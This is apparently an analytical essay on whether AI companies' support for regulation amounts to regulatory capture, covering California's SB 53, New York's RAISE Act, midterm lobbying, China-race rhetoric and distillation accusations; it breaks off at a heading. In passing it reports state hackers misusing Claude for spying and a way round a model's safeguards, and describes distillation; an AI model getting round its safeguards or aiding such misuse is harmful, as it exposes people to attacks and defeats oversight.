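In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get rules that benefit them, because each firm has enough at stake to organise and lobby, while each customer loses too little to bother. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products, or control over who may enter the business. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where railways carried freight mostly over distances too long for trucks to compete. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, so politics was not the whole explanation.

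A single firm may welcome a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading firm's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals' cost. The rivals charge more or sell less, and the market price rises by, say, $3. The leader then earns $2 more on every unit, so its profit rises if it sells as many as before. In general, the firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. This only works if the rivals that hold prices down bear the cost. If they are exempt, or work in a country where the rule doesn't apply, the leader pays more without getting a higher price.

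Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the alliances behind such rules. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups did not have to meet.

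Bootleggers and Baptists both want the shops shut, but only the Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers. So a company's position on the clauses where safety and profit conflict is better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A company using safety as a cover would want costs that fall on small rivals too, a licence that newcomers struggle to get, protection from lawsuits for anyone who complies, and a weak national law that overrides stricter local ones.

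### What a $5 million rule costs

Suppose a rule cost every AI company $5 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. A company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.01% of it. A company with revenue of $10 million would lose 50%, and would probably close. If lawmakers exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would not have to pay.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
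|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, the large company pays and the small one doesn't. The companies worst off are now those just above the line.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, draws a line of this kind. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

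A developer below the revenue line has to publish little more than its website and the model's release date, languages and intended uses. One above the line must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes both sets of requirements. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

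New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same thresholds but is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature's original version defined a large developer by its computing rather than its revenue, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The switch to revenue helps a newcomer that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, which is the kind of rival an established developer would want to burden.

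Neither law could do much to keep small companies out, since a firm with $10 million in revenue could hardly afford to train such a model. A more realistic worry is that the laws would hold back well-funded challengers. Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter thought a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. But a $5 million compliance bill would make little difference to a company spending billions on computing.

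The industry seems to have gained more from weakening these laws. To meet opponents' objections, California's legislators dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York made its cuts after pressure from the technology industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws and bills, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the modest ones that passed mostly copied what companies already did. Stigler's theory also covers this outcome, though the outcome is nearly the opposite of the one Anthropic's critics describe.

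### The accusation against Anthropic

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he would lose from such a cartel.

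Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture that October. He repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for regulation, LeCun wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they were using dubious studies to have open-source models "regulated out of existence". At the time, Meta gave away its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run them.

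The charge became a dispute between Anthropic and the government when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published in October 2025, Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

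According to the technology site The Decoder, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

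The point about the exemption is strong, because the exemption denies Anthropic the advantage that Sacks accused it of seeking. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can want thousands of start-ups to build products on its models and still prefer that none of them train a rival model. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, unions and civil society groups backed it, and the state senate had passed it 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, in the last days of the session.

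Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. That month, Amodei replied on X to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that whether a regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Sacks then objected that any new regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He wrote that models would have to wait for approval and that the United States would lose ground to China.

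Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, sides mostly with Amodei. He concedes that big restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that their customers are better off with the rules. A law can therefore favour large firms a little and still be worth having. But Sacks is right to complain about queues. Even with revenue thresholds, a three-month delay hurts a company with one new model more than a company with five products already on sale.

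### What the companies asked for and what they fought

OpenAI came closest to the behaviour the critics describe. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain capability level and be able to revoke the licences. The burden would have fallen first on the leading developers, and Altman said smaller companies and open-source projects should be spared. But any newcomer that caught up would also have needed a licence, and Stigler counted control over entry among the main favours an industry can obtain.

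In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". If he had wanted licences to keep out competitors, this was an odd time to stop supporting them, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a little-known developer could come close to OpenAI's best models. He may have decided that requiring approval would hurt OpenAI more than it helped, or he may never have expected Congress to act on his first request for licences.

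OpenAI was also trying to move costs onto other companies. Documents that TIME published in June 2023 show that the company had lobbied European officials the year before over the draft AI Act. It argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not "high-risk" in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Under that reading, OpenAI would have escaped most of the act's heaviest duties, which would have fallen instead on companies such as a small firm selling software that uses the model to sort job applications.

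Since then, the largest developers have mostly opposed the laws that would bind them.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, signed in 2025 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Endorsed | Warned the governor against rules that might drive out start-ups | Trade groups representing them opposed it or asked for changes |
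| RAISE, New York, final version 2026 | As SB 53 | Called an early version too broad, supported the law as signed | Supported the law as signed | An alliance led partly by Meta called an early version unworkable |
| Blocking state AI laws, 2025 and 2026 | People whom the state laws protect; developers would save money | Opposed unless a strong federal law comes first | Asked for it | Lobbied for it |

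SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei then told Newsom the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Anthropic gave this lukewarm support after winning changes that made the bill cheaper for itself. But OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would also have gained from any barrier to newcomers, opposed even the amended bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

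OpenAI was less direct about SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about the danger to start-ups without naming the bill. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, described the letter as "filled with misleading garbage". The start-ups Lehane worried about would have been exempt. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. OpenAI's lawyers had served a subpoena on one of them, Encode, a sponsor of the bill. OpenAI said the subpoena concerned its lawsuit with Musk.

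The dispute over federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state laws, is harder to interpret. If fifty states each passed a rule that cost a company $5 million to follow, the total would be $250 million. That is 0.5% of revenue for the company with $50 billion, but it would ruin a company with $100 million. A large firm that wanted to raise its rivals' costs might therefore prefer separate state laws, and Sacks could cite Anthropic's opposition to pre-emption as evidence for his theory. That argument fails if every state exempts small companies, as California and New York do, because most of the savings from pre-emption then go to the largest developers.

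Those developers have repeatedly asked for relief from state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to seek it. A few months later, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly pressed the Senate to ban such laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and senators voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan set out pre-emption of state laws "far more fully" than the tests, danger thresholds and inspectors on which safety would depend. A bipartisan draft bill that appeared the same week would have blocked state AI laws for three years.

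Mild federal rules with a broad clause pre-empting state laws would greatly benefit the companies. This would be regulatory capture of the kind Stigler described, and it would not depend on frightening people.

### What Amodei proposed in 2026

Anthropic's proposals became much stricter in June 2026. Federal testing was voluntary at the time, under an executive order that invited developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that frontier AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, outside testers would check each model for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government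 could block a model that failed, or reverse its release.

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed legislative framework with the essay. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich newcomer with no sales, which is exempt from the main duties in California and New York. A critic could see this test as an attempt to burden future rivals, though anyone worried about dangerous models would also want the rules to cover a company spending that much.

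Several clauses would be expensive for Anthropic. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas California caps them at $1 million. Developers would need independent evaluators, a requirement similar to the audits that California's legislators cut. Companies that obeyed the law could still be sued, and Congress could override state laws only on the exact matters covered by a rigorous federal law. A company seeking protection would have asked for the opposite on both lawsuits and state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) documents in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei repeated both positions in November. Mowshowitz often criticises Anthropic but strongly agrees with Amodei here.

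The framework offers a set of options for the agency's power to block models, and one would limit that power. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that found significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Amodei says safeguards like this prevent arbitrary or political decisions, which is a reasonable aim, but they would also protect Anthropic.

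That same month, Anthropic's Fable 5 model went offline after the government cited a way round its safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The company had asked for blocks that follow a published procedure, so its objection does not prove hypocrisy, but it suggests that the leading developers have the most to lose from a power to block models.

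Amodei's second pacing essay, in November, listed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | Who would pay most | How Anthropic could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model | Companies that train most often | It already writes such assessments |
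| Compulsory testing, with a government power to block release, training or internal use | Companies with the strongest unreleased models | Delay would hurt less well-funded rivals |
| Outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | Companies that now allow no such access | It already has them |
| A speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement | Companies that rely most on AI for their research | A rival could not suddenly overtake it |
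| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Depends on the design | Could preserve its lead |

The last principle could help or hurt Anthropic depending on how lawmakers wrote it. For example, a leader's models might score 100 on some scale and a follower's 80, with each improving by 20 points a year. If the law capped scores at 105 this year, the leader would reach 105, the follower would reach 100, and the gap would shrink to 5 points. If the law instead let each company improve by only 5 points, the gap would remain 20. Amodei's wording, that the law should moderate the rate of advance "across the industry", would fit either design, and a leader that wanted to protect its position would choose the second.

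Karpf's objection applies mostly to the first three principles. He says Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. That would raise rivals' costs and leave Anthropic's almost unchanged. This version of the accusation fits the evidence best. But the pattern is ambiguous, because a company that believed a practice was necessary would also adopt it and ask for a law requiring it.

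Karpf also expects companies to capture the embedded evaluators, who would share offices with people earning several times their salary and would eventually apply for jobs there. He argues that bank inspection only works because the government stands behind the inspectors. Anthropic's framework already addresses part of this problem. It suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, assigning some of them to companies at random, and making them wait before they can take a job with a developer. These measures would have an effect only if Congress included them in the law.

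Open-weight models raise the hardest question about who would bear the burden of new rules, and here LeCun's fear has some basis, whatever Amodei intends. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, because other people have copies. A law allowing the government to reverse a release would therefore be much harder on such developers than on Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, mainly to slow China, but this would also protect Anthropic from cheaper copies.

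### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily to influence who would write these laws. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI network of this kind, campaigns for a light national standard in place of state laws. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, including pledges. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million that year, and Andreessen's firm gave about as much. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

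On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group. In his June essay, Amodei thanks Carson for commenting on a draft.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First's network backed him. Of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries across the country, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI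 Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. Sledge links this change to a backlash against AI in both parties. He also reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

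In November, the AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million. She writes that they won the races their candidates were always going to win, but that most of the money in competitive races went to losers.

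This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that the big AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors. OpenAI's president and investors were among the main funders of a campaign against the author of a law that exempts small firms from its main duties and that OpenAI could easily afford to comply with. They evidently expected such laws to do them more harm than good. Anthropic's $20 million could fit the theory, since Stigler would expect an industry to pay to elect friendly lawmakers, but the lawmakers it supported favour rules that would bind Anthropic too.

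Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their Senate leader's office has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. So for now, Amodei can ask for the government to have the power to block his own models with little chance that it will get that power. His support would mean more if he maintained it when a bill had enough votes to override a veto and Anthropic had a new model waiting for approval.

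## How rivalry between states shapes what is said about AI danger

American politicians who oppose rules for AI often argue that the rules would help China, and companies make the same argument. People who hear only that AI is dangerous may want to slow it down, but they will probably want to speed it up if they also hear that a hostile country is about to overtake their own. Governments also tend to give more money and more exemptions from ordinary rules to people who warn of enemies than to people who warn of accidents. Political scientists have studied warnings of this kind for decades, and historians now know who was right in some of the older cases.

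### Threat inflation and securitisation

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays, defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The usual example is the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) argues that the Bush administration greatly exaggerated that case and that parts of it had no basis. The definition is hard to apply while an argument is still going on, because disinterested analysts are scarce and often cannot see the evidence.

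A chapter from the Cato Institute explains American threat inflation much as Stigler explained regulation. A few large beneficiaries promote the threat, while everyone else shares the cost. Officials also have an incentive to exaggerate, because they may lose their jobs if they dismiss a threat that turns out to be real, but if they overspend on one that never arrives, they can claim that the spending deterred it.

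In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars in Copenhagen developed a different idea, securitisation, which means moving an issue out of ordinary politics by calling it a matter of security. E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* explains that the speaker claims something's survival is at stake, says time is running out, and proposes a solution that normal rules would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, for example, President François Hollande declared that France was at war and obtained a state of emergency. Scholars who call this securitisation are describing how he gained emergency powers, not denying that the attacks were real.

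Both sides of the AI dispute use the language of emergency. Amodei wanted emergency treatment for the technology. His September essay described a grave threat, gave a deadline of 6 to 12 months, and asked for unusual measures, including permission for competitors to coordinate. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted emergency treatment for the race with China. The next day he said that losing America's edge over China "would be a national security threat", but that nobody needed to panic about AI right now. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports both remarks.

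### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that powerful could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Senator John F. Kennedy began speaking of a "missile gap" in August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

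The estimates behind the phrase varied widely. Most of the figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former diplomat Greg Thielmann. The 1961 figures come from an intelligence estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
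| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 by 1960 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 by 1960 |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| Number deployed at the end of 1960 | 2 |
| Air Force estimate, September 1961 | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The United States had at least as many ICBMs in service as the Soviet Union throughout these years. Even the CIA, which had less to gain than the Air Force, greatly overestimated how many the Soviets had.

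Several parties benefited from the error. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates throughout. Kennedy won votes with the issue and, within months of taking office, obtained two extra appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15%, according to *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited. He bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

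None of this proves that anyone lied. Thielmann thinks the motives of the Air Force and the Democrats are hard to establish, and blames much of the confusion on a bad comparison. For years analysts forecast how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and the public compared those forecasts with the number the Americans *planned* to build. Kennedy tried to find out more during an intelligence briefing in the 1960 campaign, when he asked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles referred him to the Defense Department (Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, quotes Dulles' account).

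President Eisenhower had better evidence but did not want to publish it, because he wanted to protect its source. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. From August 1960, Corona satellites photographed much more of the country. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined the pictures himself in January 1961, could not find the large launch sites he had expected, and told reporters in February that any gap was in America's favour. By September the intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force still dissented, but later research put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four.

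The September estimate also included 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet threat was serious, but more so for Western Europe than for the United States. President Lyndon Johnson later said of the period, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

### What a rival adds to a warning

A warning that AI could escape human control is a reason for any country building it to be careful. If the speaker adds that China is close behind, being careful also risks letting China get ahead, and listeners have to weigh the two dangers against each other.

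Suppose, using invented figures, that a country developing AI quickly has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe and a 10% risk of losing its lead, while a country developing it carefully has a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 40% risk of losing its lead. Speed then adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and takes 30 off the risk of losing the lead, so it is worthwhile only if losing the lead would be at least a third as bad as the catastrophe. People disagree about how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. Someone who expects it to kill everyone will hardly ever choose speed, while someone who thinks it won't happen has no reason to choose caution.

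In an essay comparing AI executives to bootleggers, Marc Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction and wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This replaces the claim that AI is dangerous with the claim that losing the race is dangerous. Different speakers can use the second claim to support quite different policies.

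| Policy | Argument from rivalry | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | China cannot catch up without American chips | American AI developers, and Chinese chipmakers that no longer face Nvidia at home | Nvidia and other exporters |
| Defence contracts | China's armed forces will adopt AI first | AI and weapons companies, military commands | Taxpayers |
| Public spending | Only the state can pay for research, factories and power on this scale | Chipmakers, data-centre builders, universities | Taxpayers |
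| Freedom from regulation | Rules slow American companies and leave Chinese ones alone | The largest developers and their investors | People whom the rules would protect |

Competition with China was an argument against regulation before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects this and many later examples. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws, one advertisement said "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare.

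In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out over how the armed forces could use Claude.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the boldest demand for public spending. Its top recommendation in 2024 was a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. AGI means systems at least as good as people at all kinds of mental work. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare", and The Wire China argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI in industry, though the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that AGI is its goal.

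Abiri objects to the race argument more generally. He argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that the leading country stays ahead for only months, and so gains very little by giving up safety rules. This is persuasive for ordinary commercial models, but weaker if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, because a lead of a few months might then grow. In that case, though, the leading country would also be the first to run systems it could not control.

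### Five conclusions from the same news

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best, although American rules restricted China's access to advanced chips. People in American technology and politics accepted that Chinese developers were catching up, but they disagreed about how to respond.

In its response to a White House request for ideas that March, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri quotes it, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. It also asked for the freedom to train on copyrighted material because, it said, Chinese developers would do so anyway. OpenAI had wanted limits on state regulation and freedom to use copyrighted material before DeepSeek released R1, but the release gave it a better argument for both. In 2024 it had told California's legislators to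 leave AI regulation to the federal government, and newspapers and authors were already suing it over copyright.

Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. In an essay that January, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's training costs were roughly in line with the normal fall in such costs, and that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. He reasoned that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies might alone build such AI and stay ahead. The controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. But they were not the easiest policy for an AI company to support, because they hurt a powerful supplier on which most of the industry depends. Amodei also relies on the controls in his case for pacing, since the further behind China is, the more time American companies have to be careful.

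In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American controls on chip exports to China "a failure". He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and pushed Chinese customers and engineers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. He argued that America would lead for longer if the whole world built AI on American chips. Nvidia had a clear financial interest in opposing the controls, as it had just lost billions of dollars on chips designed for China that it could no longer sell there. But Huang's claim about Huawei can be checked against trade figures.

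Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, advised the US government about a threat while investing in the response. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which told Congress that America was not prepared to compete with China and recommended raising non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, but it found no sign that he had broken any rules.

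Schmidt's later advice fits the pattern less well. In March 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, which Schmidt would have supported if he were interested only in public money for AI. They argued that China might respond to such a project with sabotage or a race of its own.

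President Trump used the rivalry as a reason not to slow down. On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, he compared fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming, and ruled out working with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The missile gap was a claim that the rival was ahead, whereas Trump says America is ahead "by a lot" and treats caution as a threat to that lead. Yet in December 2025 he had allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which was more powerful than any chip previously allowed, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

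Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies call the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving, but these allies have interests too. Trump had promised growth, and his supporters included investors in AI, so he had obvious reasons to dislike a slowdown. In August, David Sacks warned that a new regulator would make America lose ground to China. In September, he told the AI leaders that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Such an agreement would have lost America far more ground than a regulator, so he was probably daring them rather than advising them.

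### The distillation accusations

Supporters of export controls, which were supposed to hold China back, need to explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones. One explanation is distillation. A developer puts difficult questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and discards the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce answers like the good ones. The student learns part of what the teacher can do, at a fraction of the cost.

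In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using OpenAI's models to improve one from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. Reuters found this paper and many like it in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

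American accusations grew more serious over two years. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people they linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies by name, and in April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported.

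The most detailed official version appeared on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They wrote that the companies got round regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

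China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese regulators were milder in talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, defending distillation as a standard technique and saying they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but they promised nothing specific. Distillation is legal and common, including in the United States, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. DeepSeek wrote in the journal Nature in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's output, though the web pages in its training data contained some text that OpenAI's models had written.

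The accusation helps American developers because it makes a rival's success look like theft and gives them a reason to ask for government help. It also helps supporters of export controls, who would otherwise have to explain why the controls haven't worked better. Chinese companies benefit from denying it because they want credit for good engineering.

#### What an outsider can check

The Chinese papers are public and name the American models used, which proves that Chinese researchers distil American models. But they contain nothing about false accounts or intermediaries. The evidence for those is in the American companies' usage records, which outsiders cannot see. The agencies list the models and skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied, but provide no records or sample exchanges. As with the spy-plane photographs, those with the best evidence have reasons to keep it private, since publishing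 it would show the Chinese companies how to avoid detection.

But outsiders can check the agencies' list against public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek had published the original V3 and R1 by January 2025, but it later released updated versions, so the agencies may only have got the end date wrong. They also listed gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, among the models that Moonshot distilled. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that nobody checked the document very carefully.

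#### How much distillation explains

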